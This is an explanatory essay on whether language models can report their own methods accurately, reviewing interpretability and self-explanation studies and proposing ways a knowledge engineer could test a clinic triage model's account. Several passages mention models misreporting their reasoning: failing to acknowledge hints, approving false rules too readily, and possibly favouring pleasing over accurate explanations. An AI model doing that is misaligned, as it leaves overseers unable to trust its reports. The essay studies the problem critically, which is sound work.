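In one task, which resembled the hint tests, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The trained model then had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. It was completely right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for a Llama model with the same training. Before training, Qwen was completely right only 8.9 per cent of the time. It predicted that the answer would change in 8.6 per cent of cases, but the answer actually changed in about half.

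So training can correct the failure to mention hints, at least when a researcher asks directly about a known hint. But the model may have learned to report only this kind of fact. It also learned to report whether the hint mattered, not how it weighed the hint against its own knowledge.

A harder task was to predict the effect of changing the model's internal values. The researchers took values that Qwen had computed for "Rome is the capital of" and inserted them while it was processing "Paris is the capital of". Depending on where they made the change, the answer might switch from France to Italy. Qwen learned to predict the result correctly 64 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for Llama and 5 per cent for Qwen before training. These predictions give some information about which stages of the calculation matter, so they come closer to describing a process than Macbeth's weights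 do.

In the remaining task, Llama-3.1-8B had to describe features, the interpretable parts that researchers identify inside a model. For example, a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names. A second model scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 by comparing them with existing labels.

| Model giving the description | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, describing its own features | 76.2 |
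| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training in description | 40.1 |

The earlier version of Llama did as well as the model itself. Li and colleagues found that success depended on how similar the two models' internal values were. Using the same model guarantees this similarity, but a closely related model can have it too, so a different type of model is a weak comparison.

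The researchers also chose each feature and presented it to the model, so the model didn't have to find out which features it had used to answer a question. It would have to do that if somebody asked how it had added 36 and 59. Its training examples came from other methods of analysis, so any mistakes in those methods could have carried over to the model.

A trained model might describe itself as it is now, or it might just repeat what it learned about an earlier version. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models on explanations of their original behaviour, and the training also changed how they behaved. In the five models tested, the explanations then matched the new behaviour better than the old, which makes simple memorisation less likely. This evidence still concerns when an answer would change, not the steps that lead to it.

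### Which internal information can a model put into words?

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied this without training the model to explain itself. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they describe a way to find internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts to find patterns that make a word available in general. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

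In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped that pattern for the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time.

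These reportable patterns typically made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the total variation in the model's internal representation of a concept. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the reportable part of the item's representation with that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the rest of the representation instead.

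The most useful experiment for a knowledge engineer was about line breaks. The model continued a passage with lines of roughly equal length, starting new lines in about the right place. While it did so, no number for the line length appeared among the reportable patterns. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was, and in one case the model answered 46. When they replaced the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the model's answer changed to 65, but it still broke the lines in the same place when it continued the passage.

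Suppose an engineer had asked the model how long the lines were, received the correct answer, and written a rule that the model breaks a line when its count reaches 46. The rule would predict the line breaks well, but the count the model reports is not what controls them. When writing, the model uses the same information in a different form from the one it can report.

A similar experiment used a passage in Spanish. Replacing the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" made the model say that the passage was in French, and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In this case the pattern for "Spanish" was reportable, but the model didn't need it to write Spanish.

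Other tasks did depend on reportable patterns. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order across the model's successive layers. Ericsson and Simon thought people could also report intermediate results, but not how they retrieved each one. A model that can report 21 may likewise be unable to say how it added 4 and 17.

The method finds only concepts that correspond to single items in the model's vocabulary, which are mostly short words and parts of words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it misses some reportable information. The line-break experiment is strong evidence that the number patterns don't control the breaks, but other reportable information might still influence them.

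### Does a model know that it is looking at itself?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model introspects in a strong sense only if it has privileged access and also represents something about its own internal state, such as that its answer was a guess. A simple alarm that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an internal value passed a threshold would often be right, but it wouldn't be monitoring itself in that sense.

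They applied this argument to experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's internal values and ask whether it detects the insertion. In the original experiment, Claude models reported the insertion about 20 per cent of the time and raised no false alarms. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four models with public weights often reported an insertion in this condition, even when told to distinguish insertions from the effects of the prompt. These models seem to have detected something unusual without identifying its cause.

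Singh and colleagues could not test the original Claude models, which may be better at this. A knowledge engineer needs only a report that is accurate because of what happened inside the model, not introspection in the strong sense. But the experiment shows that a model can correctly report a change inside itself and still be wrong about the reason.

### Can a model write instructions that help it do a task?

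Another way to test a model's account of its know-how is to see whether anybody can use it. *SkillsBench* (2026) does this with "skills", folders of written instructions for AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools). An agent attempts each task without a skill, with one prepared by people, or with one written by a model. The tasks come from fields such as finance, science and office work, and a program checks the results.

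In the last condition, one agent writes the skill, and a fresh agent attempts the task with only those written instructions to help. The second agent can't see the first one's reasoning, so anything useful that the first leaves out is lost. This resembles Wilson's experiment, in which people wrote their own rules for sorting items and used them a week later.

The model-written skills made performance worse in all three combinations of model and software. Two other papers give different figures for the same benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, seems to use an earlier version, and *Skill∞* (2026) reports new tests. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with having no skill.

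| Source | Skills prepared by people | Skills written by models |
|---|---|---|
| *SkillsBench* | +18.2 to +24.8 | −8.1 to −11.5 |
| *SoK* | +16.2 | −1.3 |
| *Skill∞* | +10.9 | −2.6 |

The sizes are not directly comparable because, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains, the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions. But each time, the agents could follow good instructions, and model-written instructions did not help them on average.

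This may show that the models lacked the know-how, rather than that they couldn't put it into words. In the *Skill∞* tests, the agent without a skill failed more than half of the tasks, and for those the human instructions may have supplied facts or methods that the model lacked. The human advantage was 24 points in natural science but only 3 in office work.

The models also had to write the instructions without practice. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, they wrote each skill after seeing the task, and the next agent used it immediately. Knowledge engineers would not have expected much from an expert's first draft either. PUFF's rules, for example, needed many corrections.

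The *Skill∞* system, which starts with a generic skill and automatically optimises it, reached a success rate of 60.7 per cent, compared with 56.4 per cent for skills that people prepared and 42.9 per cent for those that models wrote unaided. So written instructions can contain what the agents needed, but the improved instructions may have included methods that the model discovered during optimisation.

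Researchers could separate the two explanations for the poor first drafts by using only tasks that a model already does reliably. They would ask the model to write down its method, then give those instructions to a weaker model that usually fails at the tasks. If the instructions helped the weaker model more than general advice on the subject did, the first model would have put some useful know-how into words, though it might use a different method itself.

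## How could a knowledge engineer's methods be used to test a model's account of its skill?

A knowledge engineer would treat a model's account of its skill as a draft to test on cases, as PUFF's engineers did with their physiologist's first rules. A good account should let someone who has nothing else predict the model's behavior more accurately than they could from a textbook.

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to decide which patients' messages need a same-day answer. Nurses agree with nearly all its decisions, and an engineer wants to know how it makes them. The clinic and its numbers are invented, and the procedure is a proposal, though researchers have tried several of its steps on real models, mostly one at a time.

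### Collecting the account

The engineer should pick a task that the model does well and consistently. If the model often fails, a poor account may only mean that it has no skill to describe. If it gives different answers to the same message, nobody can predict its answers perfectly.

Mayne and colleagues estimated how much a model's inconsistency matters by running two of their models many times. On their scale, where 100 per cent means perfect predictions, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have scored 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations scored about 35 per cent for both, so most of the shortfall had other causes. The clinic's engineer could give the model each message ten times and record its usual answer and how often it gives a different one.

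The engineer then collects a chain of thought written while the model sorts a message, an explanation written afterwards, and answers to probes such as "What would have let this one wait?" The engineer should test each separately, because one may be much more useful than another. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted how each model would answer another question about the same passage. Seeing the model's chain of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while seeing an explanation written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4.

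Much of that difference may have come from information about the passage rather than about the model. Llama's chain of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18 points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a study of yes-or-no questions, found no clear advantage for either kind of explanation.

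The engineer needs to ask about particular messages because general questions tend to produce a character sketch. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview people for an hour, then used the transcripts to predict their decisions on questions involving values. For 85 per cent of the wrong predictions, an auditor found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. Where there was relevant evidence, it matched the person's answer less often than the majority's answer did. Su and colleagues concluded that such interviews elicit traits rather than decision policies. Similarly, if the clinic's model describes itself as cautious about symptoms, the engineer has learned a trait but still can't predict what the model will do with a particular message.

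The engineer also has to ask what the model does when it sorts messages, which is different from asking it for information about sorting them. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) describes a way to build expert systems by prompting a language model for knowledge of a subject. Rules obtained this way could make a useful program, but the model might not follow them itself.

### Turning the account into predictions

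Suppose the model's account is that it marks messages as urgent if they mention chest pain, trouble breathing or a worsening symptom, unless a doctor has already dealt with the problem, and that tone and length make no difference. The engineer writes this as rules and gives them to someone who has never seen the model's decisions, since anyone who had could fill gaps in the rules from memory.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives a simple example of how an explanation leads to a prediction. A model says that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

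A statement such as "I consider the whole context" predicts nothing, and the engineer should record that instead of guessing what it means. Explanations are harder to test when the model's output is free text. If the model also wrote replies to patients, no explanation could predict the exact wording, but an explanation could narrow the possibilities to, say, replies that advise calling an ambulance.

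Teachback is useful at this stage. The engineer explains the rules to the model and asks it to correct them before anyone tests them. Because a model may agree too readily, the engineer could slip in a false rule, for example that every message from a patient over 70 is urgent. If the model approves that rule, its approval of the others is little evidence that they are correct.

### Is the account better than a textbook?

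Nursing textbooks also give rules for deciding which patients to see first, and the model has probably learned from many of them. So the engineer has someone apply one textbook's rules to the same 200 new messages. The rules from the model's account correctly predict 168 of the model's 200 decisions, and the textbook's rules predict 160.

| | Textbook right | Textbook wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's account right** | 144 | 24 |
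| **Model's account wrong** | 16 | 16 |

The two sets of rules make the same prediction on 160 messages, so these messages can't show which set is better. The sets differ on the other 40, where the model's account is right 24 times and the textbook 16 times.

A sign test calculates how easily chance could produce a split like this. If each set of rules were equally likely to be right whenever they disagreed, the 40 messages would be like 40 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 16, in either direction, would happen about 27 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.27). The account's higher score is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. The split would have to be at least 27 to 13 for that probability to fall below 5 per cent.

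The engineer could get more from the same effort by first applying both sets of rules to thousands of messages, which takes little computing, and then running the model on 200 for which their predictions differ. If the model's account was again right 60 per cent of the time, the split would be 120 to 80 and p would be about 0.006. The engineer would still need some ordinary messages to measure how well either set of rules predicts the model's behaviour on them.

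Rules that beat the textbook's would not establish privileged access, because another model that had studied the same decisions might write even better ones. A real advantage may also be too small for a test of this size to detect. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations scored only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models, depending on the model family. They could measure such small differences because they had 7,000 pairs of cases.

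### Changing what the account calls irrelevant

According to its own account, the clinic's model ignores tone. To check this, the engineer can rewrite 50 messages to sound politer or angrier, without changing the symptoms, and count how many decisions change. The engineer should also delete details that the account lists as decisive, such as a symptom getting worse, because a model that gave every message the same answer would pass the first check.

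*Would this change your answer?* describes an automated version of this method. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour in another model's responses to real users, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code that picked a random whole number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the code returned numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the error.

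If Gemma had explained its answer by describing the arithmetic, the explanation would have missed the cause, and so would an engineer who tested only the arithmetic. A complete investigation cost about one or two dollars. No human expert would answer the same question 60 times as if for the first time.

An edit can change more than the engineer intends. Making a message politer may also make the pain sound milder, so a nurse should check that each rewritten message still describes the same medical problem. The researchers who studied Gemma similarly removed from their evaluation edits that changed several things at once.

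### Tough cases, limited information and corrections

Engineers often have to wait for a tough case to turn up when they study a human expert, but they can write one for a model at any time. For example, they could write a message in which a patient jokes that the stairs are killing him, or one that cheerfully asks about a repeat prescription and mentions a numb arm at the end. The model's account and the textbook are most likely to disagree on messages like these. But the model, like a person, may switch to a different method for an odd message.

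In a limited-information test, the engineer hides nearly all of a message and lets the model ask for facts one at a time. Its questions show what it looks for when it has to ask. At the clinic, it receives the whole message at once and may work differently. If it never asks for the patient's age during the test, the engineer can change the ages in complete messages to see whether the model's output changes.

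The engineer can improve the account by borrowing from ripple-down rules. When the rules mispredict the model's decision on a message, the engineer shows the model that message beside a similar one that the rules got right, and asks which difference mattered. Suppose the model answers that the first patient lives alone. The engineer can check this answer, as nobody could with the thyroid experts' choices, by removing that detail and running the message again. The engineer adds an exception only if the decision changes.

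After several corrections, the rules will fit the messages that prompted those corrections, so the engineer should stop changing the rules and test them on new messages. The engineer should also correct the textbook's rules the same number of times. Otherwise, the comparison would be as uneven as the one in the soybean study.

### Teaching the skill to a novice

The engineer can also give the account to somebody who can't yet do the task, such as a new receptionist or a weaker model, and give other novices the textbook's rules or no guidance for comparison. The engineer then needs to measure how often the novices agree with the nurses, which shows whether the guidance is useful, and how often they agree with the model, especially where it departs from the nurses. Novices who improve only in their agreement with the nurses have learned to sort messages, but not how this model sorts them.

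The results will depend partly on who the novice is. In Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy in predicting answers by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model had less room to improve. People's predictions improved too. *Would this change your answer?* found that explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

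In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether some of the world's best chess players could learn from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess by playing against itself. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal values that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered. They called these patterns concepts.

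To find concepts worth teaching, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later one, trained it on examples of each concept, and tested it on new positions. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also removed concepts that they could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

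| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

The study had no control group of players who learned something else. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or they may just have realised that the answers were often strange moves and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think it is less likely with players this strong. They did have a control when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Each grandmaster learned different concepts, so the researchers could have added a similar check by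 also testing each player on concepts taught only to the others.

The researchers took the concepts from AlphaZero's internals rather than its own report, so the study doesn't test self-description. They didn't give the players written descriptions, and weren't sure that their own descriptions fully captured the concepts. The players learned from examples, as apprentices do. The clinic's engineer should therefore include novices who see only a sample of the model's decisions. If they learn as much as novices who also read the model's account, the account has added nothing.

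Chess also gives a reason to expect some accounts to fail. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. If the deeper layers use different concepts, a description in ordinary chess terms would leave out much of what determines the move, though these layers might instead represent the human concepts in a form that the method missed.

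### How questioning a model differs from questioning a person

A model doesn't get tired, and it keeps no memory of the first attempt when an engineer runs it on the same case again. The engineer can also put each probe to a separate copy of the conversation, so that one answer doesn't influence the next. Exact repetition requires the same version of the model and settings that remove random variation. If the supplier replaces the model, the engineer has to repeat the tests.

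An engineer with access to the model's internal values can examine those too. *Would this change your answer?* tested three tools that translate them into something readable. A strong model used each tool to help predict whether an edit would change another model's behaviour, but did no better than when it had only the conversation. The tools usually detected both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but seldom the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's output included the cause explicitly in only 0.6 per cent of cases. However, the researchers didn't allow the tools to alter anything inside the model. Other researchers had used such alterations to confirm their account of how Claude does addition.

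Other differences make a model harder to question. The clinic's model has probably learned from many explanations by nurses, so an account that sounds like a good nurse's is not evidence of how the model works.

The model may also use different methods under different prompts. If the engineer asks the clinic's model to explain each decision, it may work through written steps that it skips when it only has to output "today" or "can wait". The engineer should compare the model's decisions with and without the request for an explanation. If the decisions often differ, the explanations don't describe the model's usual method, but the methods could differ even when the decisions match, as in the line-break experiment.

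Finally, companies train models partly on ratings of their answers, which may have rewarded pleasing explanations over accurate ones. Mayne and colleagues' results are mixed. Explanations helped prediction least for moral dilemmas (6 per cent, against 43 per cent for diabetes), as one might expect if training had taught models to sound principled. But when the models judged people's incomes, misleading explanations became more common after changes to education or occupation, not after changes to sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts, rather than hiding a bias. Results from another model, Olmo 3, at different points in its training also suggest that explanations may become more faithful in the later stages.

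The engineer could test for this at the clinic by asking the model for the account twice, telling it the first time that patients will read the account and the second time that a programmer will use it to predict the model's decisions, including its mistakes. If the second account predicted new decisions better, the first had left out something the model was able to report.
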